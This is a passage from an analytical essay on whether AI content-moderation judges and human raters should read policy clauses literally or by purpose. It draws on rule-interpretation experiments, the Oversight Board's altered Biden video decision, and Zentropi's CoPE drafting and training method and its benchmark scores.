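Both the rule's text and its purpose predicted the verdicts, but most volunteers said the quiet dog's owner had broken the rule even though the dog hardly bothered anyone. They thought the guide dog was just as much a dog as the quiet one and no more of a nuisance, yet 42 percentage points fewer said its owner had broken the rule. Neither the text nor the stated purpose accounts for that difference. Volunteers probably thought a blind customer ought to be able to bring the dog in, whatever the restaurant owner intended.

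The second study had 200 volunteers and used four rules, including a ban on shoes in a house to keep it clean. The researchers compared people who broke only the text, such as a visitor in brand-new shoes, with people who defeated only the purpose, such as a barefoot visitor with muddy feet. The predicted chance that a volunteer would find a violation was 62 per cent for breaches of the text alone and 22 per cent for breaches of the purpose alone. Volunteers with legal training showed the same pattern.

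This literal tendency depended on the questions people were asked. In the fourth study, 364 people rated how much they agreed that someone had broken a rule, on the same 1-to-7 scale. Some also judged whether the person was morally blameworthy.

| | Broke only the text | Defeated only the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| No question about blame | 3.46 | 3.54 |
| Question about blame as well | 4.58 | 3.45 |

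When they weren't asked about blame, people treated the two kinds of case almost identically. Struchiner and colleagues think that people who could give their moral opinion separately took the question about the rule to mean whether the person had done what the words forbid. An evaluator who wants literal labels from human raters could try separately asking them whether the item is harmful.

When a rule's wording is unclear, knowing its purpose may not settle for ordinary readers whether someone broke it. In one case from the third study, a legislature bans sending text messages while driving, to prevent accidents. A driver dictates a message to his phone and causes a serious crash. People blamed him (average rating 5.38) but leaned slightly against saying he had broken the law (3.11). Only about ten people answered each question about this case, so it is only an illustration. Across all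 24 unclear cases in the study, verdicts about the rule correlated about equally with judgements of the text (0.55) and of blame (0.61).

In *Moral Appraisals Guide Intuitive Legal Determinations*, Flanagan, de Almeida and colleagues (2023) asked whether people who depart from a rule's text are following its author's purpose or their own morals. They gave 127 law students rules with either a good purpose or a bad one. For example, one rule allowed only trained staff into a nuclear power plant's control room, either to prevent accidents or to hide inhumane radiation experiments. If the students cared about what the rule-maker wanted, they should have counted defeating the purpose as a violation in both versions.

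The rule's purpose affected the students' judgments only when that purpose was good. Their agreement that someone had broken the rule rose by about 2 points on a seven-point scale when the action defeated a good purpose, and by 0.35, which was not statistically significant, when it defeated a bad one. So human raters who appear to follow the spirit of a rule may be applying their own view of what is right, which matches the author's when they share her aims. In later experiments from the same paper, people departed further from the text under time pressure and moved back towards it when they had time to reflect.

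*Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism* (Hannikainen, 2022) reports surveys and experiments with 5,794 participants. People in 15 countries tended to put the letter of a rule above its spirit, though how strongly varied a lot by country. Legal experts were more literal than other people. One of the rules, described in Georgetown Law's *Do People Prefer the Text or the Spirit of the Law?* (2023), punished any driver whose breath contained a trace of alcohol. A driver who had used mouthwash broke the rule's text but not its purpose, and a driver who had taken ecstasy did the reverse.

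Hannikainen's team then had pairs of participants play a game that rewarded them for giving the same answer without communicating. This made them follow the literal meaning more closely. Two moderators in that position may disagree about whether quoting a leaflet is dangerous or helpful, and they can't compare views, but they can both see the word "calculate". The experiment suggests that a company that rewards its raters for agreeing with one another will get more literal labels.

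Text and purpose both affect language models' verdicts too. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, found both effects in all four models in their first experiment, even on cases written after the models' training data ended. None of these experiments shows how a judge should decide, but they make it risky to assume that every competent reader would put what the author wanted ahead of the literal words.

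### Reasons to want a literal judge

Users of a published policy can't follow guidance they have never seen, as the Goebbels quotation case showed. This is a strong objection to enforcing an undisclosed intention, but it doesn't rule out considering a clause's purpose if the company prints its rationale next to the clause, where users can read it.

Literal verdicts should also be easier to predict. Struchiner and colleagues summarise the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer's argument that applying a rule's text takes less time and effort than looking for the best outcome in every case. Schauer adds that judges who look for the best outcome will often make more mistakes overall, because moral decisions are more complicated than following words. Even well-meaning people need fixed rules if they disagree about what is good. A policy team may never agree on how much risk justifies quoting a dose,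 but it can agree on a sentence that everyone can plan around.

Some experimental evidence suggests that attention to the words reduces bias. In *Reducing Sympathy Bias*, Katz tested 300 laypeople and 339 legal practitioners. Sympathy for one side influenced their decisions less when they were told to focus on the plain meaning of the law than when they were told to focus on what the legislature intended.

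However, a literal reading is predictable only to the extent that the words are precise. *Standard Textualism* argues that modern textualism mostly fails to produce firm rules, partly because ordinary language is imprecise. A speed limit of 30 km/h is a firm rule, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard that leaves much to the reader's judgment. "Dosage advice" is closer to a standard. Predictability is therefore a good argument for reading "calculate" literally but a weak one for "advice", because two literal readers can reach opposite verdicts about what counts as advice.

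When a term in a contract has two reasonable readings, courts often adopt the one that is worse for the party who drafted it. The drafter could have written a clearer term, and the other party usually had no say in the wording. A platform's users don't negotiate its content policy either, so there is a fair argument for giving them the benefit of an ambiguous clause. This would also encourage the platform to write clearer clauses.

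The principle applies only to ambiguous terms, so it doesn't help an AI judge that reads literally when the words are clear but the author meant something else. It also determines who should bear the consequences of bad drafting, not what the drafter meant. And it requires a party whose interests oppose the drafter's. When a platform removes a post, the user who wrote it loses something. But when a company blocks its own assistant's reply to a patient, the patient might lose useful information or might be spared a misquoted dose, so it isn't obvious which reading would be "against the drafter".

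### The altered video of President Biden

A literal verdict can also show that a rule is badly designed. The Oversight Board's *Altered Video of President Biden* (2024) concerned a seven-second clip that a Facebook user posted in May 2023. The original footage showed Joe Biden placing an "I Voted" sticker above his adult granddaughter's chest, as she had asked. The clip looped the moment of contact to make it look like inappropriate touching, and the caption called him a "sick pedophile".

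Meta's manipulated media policy covered only videos made or altered with AI that showed people saying words they hadn't said. This clip showed Biden *doing* something he hadn't done, and nobody had used AI to alter it. The Board agreed with Meta that the post didn't break the policy. The majority added that the looping was obvious, so viewers could easily tell the footage had been edited. A minority thought the clip might still fall within the "spirit of the policy" because it could mislead an average user.

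The Board then criticised the rule it had just applied, calling it incoherent and too narrow to achieve any conceivable objective. Phones come with simple editing tools, and a video altered without AI can mislead people just as badly. The Board recommended that Meta extend the rule to audio, to actions as well as speech, and to every method of alteration. It also asked Meta to say what harm the policy was meant to prevent, and to label misleading videos that broke no other rule instead of removing them.

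The rule's wording seems to have matched what Meta meant it to cover. Meta told the Board that when it introduced the rule, it considered videos of speech the most misleading kind and the easiest to detect reliably. The restriction to speech was therefore a choice, even if it had become a poor one by 2023. The general aim of stopping people from being misled was broader than the rule, but an AI judge that removed the clip to serve that aim would have departed from both the wording and the intended coverage.

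It would also have guessed wrong about how Meta would fix the policy. Meta accepted in its response to the decision, *Altered Video of President Biden*, that its approach was too narrow. It said it would start labelling a wider range of AI-generated content in May 2024 and, in July, stop removing videos solely because they were manipulated. So Meta covered more content but made the penalty milder. Removing the clip under the manipulated media rule would have been a mistake under the old policy, and the new one no longer allowed removal on that ground alone.

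The literal verdict wasn't the only cause of this change. Meta had started reviewing the policy in spring 2023, well before the Board decided the case. The Board also explained why the rule needed rewriting, which an AI judge that returns only a 0 or 1 can't do. Even if such a judge returns "no violation" thousands of times, someone has to look at the results to discover a problem with the rule.

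### Absurd results, loopholes and slips

Literal readings can have absurd results, as in an Irish case that Flanagan and colleagues describe. Roderick Jones, an Australian, applied for Irish citizenship, which required one year's "continuous residence" immediately before the application. In 2019 the High Court consulted the Oxford English Dictionary and took "continuous" to mean unbroken. On that reading, a single day trip abroad would have disqualified him. The Court of Appeal called this "overly literal" and allowed up to six weeks of foreign travel.

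A defender of literal judges can fairly reply that the High Court misread "continuous residence" because it looked up one word and missed how people use the phrase. People who live in Dublin don't stop living there when they go on holiday, so the ordinary meaning permits some travel. But ordinary meaning doesn't explain why the limit should be six weeks instead of five or ten. That number came from the justice minister's existing policy on absences, which the Court of Appeal accepted as reasonable. An AI judge that made up its own limit would be writing policy.

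Even the best literal reading produces some absurd results. The clause against calculating doses does cover the pharmacy student's homework, so a literal judge can only report that the reply breaks the clause, and the company has to decide whether to release it anyway. This works if a person can review such cases before anyone is harmed, but it works badly if the judge automatically blocks replies to millions of users.

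Loopholes cause the opposite problem by letting through items the author wanted to stop. Suppose the policy bans recommending a higher dose than the doctor prescribed, and the assistant writes, "I'm not recommending it, but most people in your position take three." A judge that passes this reply because of the disclaimer has misread the clause. In ordinary conversation the sentence is a recommendation, so a competent literal reader would flag it.

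Other loopholes are real gaps. If the clause covers only prescription medicines, a judge cannot honestly read it to cover a dangerous dose of a supplement. People who want to cause harm may look for such gaps, and predictable verdicts make them easier to find. Schauer's argument depends on following the text producing fewer bad outcomes overall, which is less likely when some users are searching for gaps. A platform can respond by amending the clause quickly. It could also include a general clause against evading the rules, which would give the judge a text to apply, but users would find its scope harder to predict.

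Drafting errors are the best argument for departing from a policy's literal wording. In the Biden case, the Board noticed an apparent error in one of Meta's two published versions of its manipulated media policy. Read literally, that version applied to videos that would mislead an average person into believing they were the product of AI. Meta presumably meant the reverse, because a fake is dangerous when viewers don't realise it is fake. A judge that applied the sentence as written could have allowed a flawless fake and flagged genuine footage that looked artificial.

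Nobody should want that verdict, and the literal judge's defenders don't have to accept it. Any careful reader can find and correct the error without asking the author, because the sentence makes no sense beside the rest of the policy and the other published version has the sensible wording. The word "calculate" in the dosage clause is also a mistake in a sense, but a reader can't detect it. The clause makes sense as a ban on calculations, and only the author knows that somebody misinformed her about the incident.

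It is reasonable for a judge to correct a policy's wording when readers who have only the policy would agree that it contains a slip and agree on the right wording. Making the correction is then part of reading the policy well. If those readers would need the author to tell them, the judge should apply the policy as written and leave the correction to the author.

### Policies with instructions for their readers

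A policy can also include instructions about how to read it. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks Claude to choose the reading that makes the document most coherent wherever it needs interpretation. Claude should consider the text, Anthropic's explanations and views about particular cases, and its own understanding of Anthropic's broader intentions.

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, told models to respect both the letter and the spirit of instructions by considering the intent and context behind them. That guidance is mainly about requests from developers and users, so it doesn't directly settle how a model should interpret the Spec's own clauses.

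These documents address the model, though a separate judge may check its replies. But if a company gives the judge the whole constitution, the request for a coherent reading is part of the text. A judge that ignored that request and applied one sentence by its dictionary meaning would not be following the letter of the document. A policy could instead require reviewers to read its clauses literally and forbid them from extending the clauses to similar cases. A judge that then blocked a reply based on a clause's purpose rather than its wording would be disobeying a written instruction.

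Even with an instruction of this kind, two readers who both want the most coherent version of a policy may disagree about which one that is, especially if its principles conflict. Razeghi recommends recording why a system put one principle above another, so that others can review the choice. A purposive judge should also record the purpose it attributed to the policy.

### What the company hired the judge to do

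If the policy has no such instruction, one proposal is that whether a literal verdict is wrong depends on the judge's job. Under the "calculate" clause, a judge that allows the leaflet reply is right if the company is testing what the text covers, and wrong if the judge is supposed to act as the author's agent. If nobody has told the judge which job it has, the company has given it an incomplete task.

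A literal judge's score depends on whether it is measured against the policy's text or the author's intent. Suppose a golden set has 1,000 replies. On 30 of them the words clearly require one verdict and the author meant the other, and on the remaining 970 the two agree. A literal judge gets 950 of the 970 right and follows the words on all 30. It scores 98 per cent against the text and 95 per cent against the author's intent. The three-point gap comes entirely from replies the judge read correctly, so a company couldn't close it by choosing a judge that reads more accurately.

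The proposal is mostly right, but an agent doesn't always serve the author by giving her the verdict she wants on each item. The company may also want its moderators to enforce the published policy as written, because users rely on it and because exceptions are hard to apply consistently. Meta left the Biden clip up under its own rule and then changed the rule. An employee who had removed the clip because Meta disliked misleading videos would not have served the company better.

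A verdict can also be wrong for the author's agent without being the judge's fault, as when the story of the wrong-strength leaflet stayed in a file and the judge didn't see it. The judge is at fault only if it was given the author's meaning and told to follow it, but still followed the literal wording.

The judge doesn't need to know which job it has on the 970 replies where text and intent agree, so "incomplete" is too strong for most of its work. A prompt can also make the job obvious without naming it. If a company asks a judge to find clauses that need rewriting, it wants to know what the words cover, and a judge that quietly corrected them would hide the clauses the company is looking for. The missing instruction matters on the other 30 replies, if nothing else in the prompt shows what the company wants.

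The company could avoid part of the problem by asking the judge to return the verdict that the words require, then say separately whether it thinks the author could have meant that result, and why. For the pharmacy student's homework, the judge might return "violation" and add that the clause seems meant to protect patients and no patient is involved. A person could then release the reply and add an exception to the clause.

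This wouldn't help with the leaflet reply. Under the "calculate" clause, a judge with no other information would return "no violation" and have no reason for doubt, because nothing in the policy indicates that the author was misinformed. The author would find out only by reading some of the replies the judge had allowed.

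## Can a policy be rewritten until its readers agree?

If the dosage clause left only one defensible verdict on every reply, its author, trained experts and a crowd of patients would all give the same labels, apart from mistakes. The company then wouldn't have to choose whose reading to use. Zentropi, which develops a small AI judge called CoPE (Content Policy Evaluator), has published a method for writing policies like this.

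*CoPE* (December 2025), by Zentropi's Samidh Chakrabarti, David Willner and colleagues, calls a policy deterministic if readers reach the same verdicts without conferring. Its example of a vague rule is "prohibit offensive content about protected groups". The deterministic alternative prohibits only calls for violence, defines "violence" and lists the groups.

### Binocular Labeling

The team calls its drafting method Binocular Labeling. It has six steps:

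1. A person drafts the policy.
2. An AI model (the team used Claude 3 Opus) rewrites it in different words, with instructions to keep the meaning, format and length the same. A person then corrects any odd phrasing.
3. SafetyKit, a moderation tool that ran on GPT-4, labels a collection of posts under the reworded policy, then labels the same posts under the original.
4. The team sets aside every post whose two labels match. It reviews the mismatches and keeps whichever label is the more faithful reading of the original draft.
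5. The team revises the draft, drawing on the mismatches and on SafetyKit's explanations of its labels.
6. It repeats the process with a new rewording until the two sets of labels agree with an F1 above 0.9.

F1 here measures how well two sets of labels agree, whether or not either set is correct. Suppose SafetyKit flags 200 of 1,000 posts under each wording, and 180 of them are the same posts. The F1 is 2 × 180 / (200 + 200), or 0.9, with 40 mismatches. If it flagged 500 posts under each wording and 450 were the same, the F1 would also be 0.9, but with 100 mismatches. The threshold therefore allows more mismatches when violations are common.

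A mismatch can reveal an unclear phrase. For example, a reworded dosage clause might ban "recommending how much prescription medicine to take". If SafetyKit flags the leaflet reply under "dosage advice" but not under "recommending", the drafter learns that "advice" needs a definition. OpenAI's revision loop also uses discrepancies, but experts must first label every example, whereas with Binocular Labeling people read only the mismatches.

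The draft doesn't cause every mismatch. The rewording may have changed the meaning, or the tool's verdict may have changed at random, as several judges' verdicts did when Weng and colleagues reran identical prompts.

### Contradictory Example Training

The team then used its policies to train CoPE. Each training example had a policy, a post and a label. For each subject, such as hate speech, the team wrote one moderate policy and four variants that were stricter or more permissive. For some subjects, it also made three to five variants of each policy with smaller changes, such as removing one protected group from the list. This produced about 15 to 25 policies for each of those subjects, and the same post could break some of them and comply with others.

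Chakrabarti and Willner's team calls this Contradictory Example Training. It prevents a model from succeeding just by learning what hate speech usually looks like. In the dosage example, one policy might ban every statement of a dose, and another might ban only doses that differ from the leaflet. The leaflet reply breaks the first policy and complies with the second, so a model that ignores the policy must get one wrong.

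Song and colleagues applied the same idea to images. They made 1,908 pairs of training examples. Each pair combines one image with a policy that blocks it and a policy that allows it, so a model that looked only at the image would be right on exactly half of the examples.

The training works only if each policy determines one answer. If "dosage advice" allows either verdict on the leaflet reply, the label reflects the labeller's preference, which the model can't get from the text. It would have to learn the labeller's habits or fall back on general ideas about chatbots and medicine, which the team wanted to prevent. The verdicts don't have to be wise, so even a foolish policy that bans every mention of tablets would be good training material.

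### CoPE's scores

CoPE has 9 billion parameters and runs on a single consumer graphics card. The 2025 paper compares it with the much larger GPT-4o. Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B* (May 2026), the model card for CoPE's successor, gives new scores for the original CoPE on a test set with revised labels. These are the F1 scores:

| Test | CoPE, 2025 | GPT-4o, 2025 | Original CoPE, 2026 test |
|---|---|---|---|
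| Hate speech, internal | 91% | 87% | 81% |
| Hate speech, public Ethos set | 84% | 84% | Not reported |
| Toxicity, internal | 90% | 75% | 77% |
| Sexual content, internal | 89% | 82% | 95% |
| Self-harm, internal | 88% | 88% | 91% |
| Harassment, internal | 73% | 30% | 71% |

CoPE matched or beat GPT-4o on all six of these tests in 2025. But the same method produced the labels for the internal tests and the training data. The team kept the test posts and test policies out of the training data, so CoPE couldn't have memorised the answers, but it could still have learned how SafetyKit and the team usually decide close calls. CoPE had no lead on Ethos, a public dataset that other people labelled. That fits this explanation, although one dataset isn't enough to establish it.

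The 2026 scores are another reason for caution. The same model scored ten points lower on hate speech and six points higher on sexual content, so the test must have changed. Zentropi says it relabelled the test set, and it may also have changed some posts or policies. If the new labels explain much of the movement, the earlier policies left more room for interpretation than an F1 above 0.9 suggests. On the new hate speech test, GPT-5.4 scored 91 per cent and CoPE's successor scored 87.

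Harassment seems especially hard to define precisely. In 2025 GPT-4o caught only 17 per cent of the labelled violations, but all of its flags were correct. On the 2026 test GPT-5.4 caught 95 per cent, but only 60 per cent of its flags were correct. No model on that test had an F1 above 75 per cent. Chakrabarti and colleagues could not tell whether CoPE's low score in 2025 came from inconsistent labels or the difficulty of the subject. The 2026 results suggest that the problem isn't limited to CoPE.

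The toxicity results are more favourable to the training method. Zentropi defined toxicity narrowly, as incivility towards other people in the conversation. On the 2026 test, GPT-5.4 caught every labelled violation, but only 41 per cent of its flags were correct, compared with 76 per cent for CoPE's successor. GPT-5.4 may have applied a broader, more familiar idea of toxicity despite the definition. The successor may have followed the definition more closely, or it may have learned Zentropi's unwritten conventions, and we can't tell which from the scores.

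### Consistency and fidelity

A policy's verdicts are consistent if they stay the same when somebody rewords the policy or another reader applies it. They are faithful if they match what the chosen authority meant. Binocular Labeling measures only consistency.

The person who wrote the clause against calculating doses also wanted it to block leaflet replies. A reworded version might ban "working out how much of a prescription medicine to take". SafetyKit would probably allow the leaflet reply under both versions. The labels would match, so the team would set the reply aside and the author would not learn that her clause had failed to block it.

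Suppose the two sets of labels match on 960 of 1,000 replies, and the author would reject 30 of the matching labels. If reviewers corrected the 40 mismatches and revised the clause until both wordings produced the same label for every reply, those 30 labels would still be wrong. But if the author also checked a random 100 of the 960 matches, she would have about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 30.

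Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether rewriting unclear instructions brings AI judges' ratings closer to people's. They gave five AI judges scoring instructions (rubrics) for news summaries, medical conversations and chatbot dialogues. An AI editor rewrote the parts of each rubric on which the judges disagreed most, without seeing any human ratings. As a control, it rewrote an equal number of other parts in a separate version.

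On the summaries, agreement between the judges rose from 0.58 to 0.65 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa. Agreement was 0.57 with the control version, so it mattered which parts the editor rewrote. But the judges came no closer to the expert raters, with a rank correlation of 0.50 before the rewrite and 0.49 after it. On the other two datasets, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the standard Han and Kim set in advance.

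These rubrics mostly measured quality instead of policy violations, and the editor made only one attempt at each part. But the likely explanation applies to content policies too. An editor who knows only that judges disagree about a clause can't tell which reading its author intended. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find unclear clauses, then using a small set of human labels or the original instructions to decide what the clauses should say.

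Zentropi's team drafted the policies, chose the more faithful label for each mismatch, and used its "expert discretion" on the edge cases that remained after the last revision. The hardest labels therefore depended on the team's judgement as well as the policy text.

### Determinate for whom?

*CoPE* says its training needs policies on which people agree with an F1 of at least 0.9. But its drafting steps measure whether one tool gives the same answers under two wordings, which is an easier test to pass.

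Majumdar and colleagues found that when Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 disagreed about whether a Bluesky post was rude, Gemma more often cited the definition of rudeness and Qwen more often cited the exceptions to it. A tool that favoured the exceptions would probably do so under both wordings of the policy, so the drafter would see no mismatch. Testing the finished policy on a second model and several people would be more likely to expose the problem.

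A wording can also suit one judge better than another. The original CoPE scored 95 per cent on sexual content in the 2026 test, but its successor scored 81. Zentropi recommends fixing this with a policy that is "well-matched to your golden dataset", and advises customers who switch to the new model to revise their old policies against a labelled golden set, because the best phrasing may have changed. This is practical advice for improving a product, but it makes the golden set the authority. Customers adjust the policy text until the judge reproduces the set's labels, and somebody still has to decide what those labels should be.

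Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, define a policy's ambiguity relative to its readers. They ask a group of raters whether the policy permits each case in a set. In the simplest version, if a share p of the raters answers yes, disagreement on that case is 4p(1 − p), which is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the raters split evenly. The policy's ambiguity score is the average disagreement across all the cases.

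The crowd's seven-to-three split over the leaflet reply gives a disagreement of 4 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.84. If a test contains one such reply and nine that everyone agrees on, the dosage clause scores 0.084. If half of the replies are like the leaflet reply and everyone agrees on the rest, it scores 0.42. A company can therefore make a policy look clear by testing it on easy items, so anyone who claims that a policy is determinate should say who read it and what they applied it to.

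Asking an AI model whether a policy looks clear is a poor substitute for this kind of test. Dong and colleagues constructed 20 policies to separate how decisive a text sounds from how much its readers disagree about it. Models that rated the texts directly ranked them in almost the reverse of the correct order. However, the researchers had designed the set to expose this weakness and had simulated its readers with a language model. On 20 university speech policies, the ambiguity scores from simulated readers and real people had a correlation of only 0.48. A drafter can use simulated readers to look for problems, but should check the final text with people.

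### What a clear clause can miss

To keep its policies open to only one reading, the CoPE team excluded criteria that depend on whether a claim is true or what its writer intended. The method therefore can't handle an ordinary ban on misinformation, or an exception for people who quote a Nazi to criticise a politician.

A drafter can sometimes replace a test of the user's intention with a test of what the user wrote. A sample policy in OpenAI's guide to gpt-oss-safeguard allows the question "Where can I buy Benadryl?" but flags it if the user adds "to try the challenge". The judge only has to check for the stated purpose, so users who have the same plan but don't mention it won't be flagged.

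Making a clause clearer can also change what it covers. Nearly everyone would agree on how to apply "The assistant must not state a number of tablets." But this clause wrongly blocks "Each pack contains 28 tablets" and wrongly allows "Double your usual dose". In the CoPE team's own example, the clearer rule also allows a post that compares a protected group to vermin, because the post is offensive but doesn't call for violence. Readers may agree more on the new rule because it requires less, as with He and colleagues' revised rule on torture.

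Adding definitions and exceptions can close some of these gaps, but it makes the policy longer. OpenAI's guide says gpt-oss-safeguard can give reasonable results with policies of about 10,000 tokens (word fragments), but that early tests favoured 400 to 600 tokens, which is only a few hundred words.

Some vagueness may be worth keeping. Dong and colleagues point out that a flexible rule can adapt to new circumstances, and that people who share a broad goal can sometimes agree on a vague text and leave the details for later. They looked for this kind of agreement in four online consultations on ride-hailing and climate policy, but vaguer proposals were no more likely to win support from both main opinion groups.

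### Moving the decision to the drafting stage

When readers want the same verdict and disagree only because of the wording, rewriting the policy removes the need to choose whose reading counts. In a trial run for Han and Kim's study, one criterion passed a response only if it did *not* ask the user for more information. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that a response failed this test, but recorded the criterion as met. This was clearly wrong whatever the criterion's author might say, and simpler output instructions might prevent it. Rewriting can also fix a clause that doesn't specify whether the judge should label the assistant's reply or the whole conversation. Once the drafter specifies which, the author, the experts and the crowd should all give the same labels.

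The leaflet dispute is different because people want different outcomes. The drafter could ban "any statement of a dose, including one quoted from a leaflet", and every careful reader would then label the leaflet reply a violation. Their agreement would show that the clause is clear, but a patient who wants the printed information could still object to the rule. Rewriting the clause moves the decision from the labeler to the drafter. This is often an improvement, because the company decides once, before the judge starts blocking replies, and users can read the rule and argue against it.

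A company can find out which kind of dispute it has by asking people two questions about each disputed item: what the clause requires, and what they think should happen. If they disagree about the first but agree about the second, the drafter can write the verdict they all want into the clause. If they also disagree about the second, somebody has to choose a verdict, and the drafter can only record that choice.

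Neither kind of rewriting settles every future case. The new clause covers a dose "quoted from a leaflet", but a user may ask the assistant whether the dose in a photographed Portuguese leaflet is higher than the one she takes now, and the assistant could answer "yes" without stating a dose. The drafter can add a rule about comparisons in the next version, but until then the judge has to decide under the current one.
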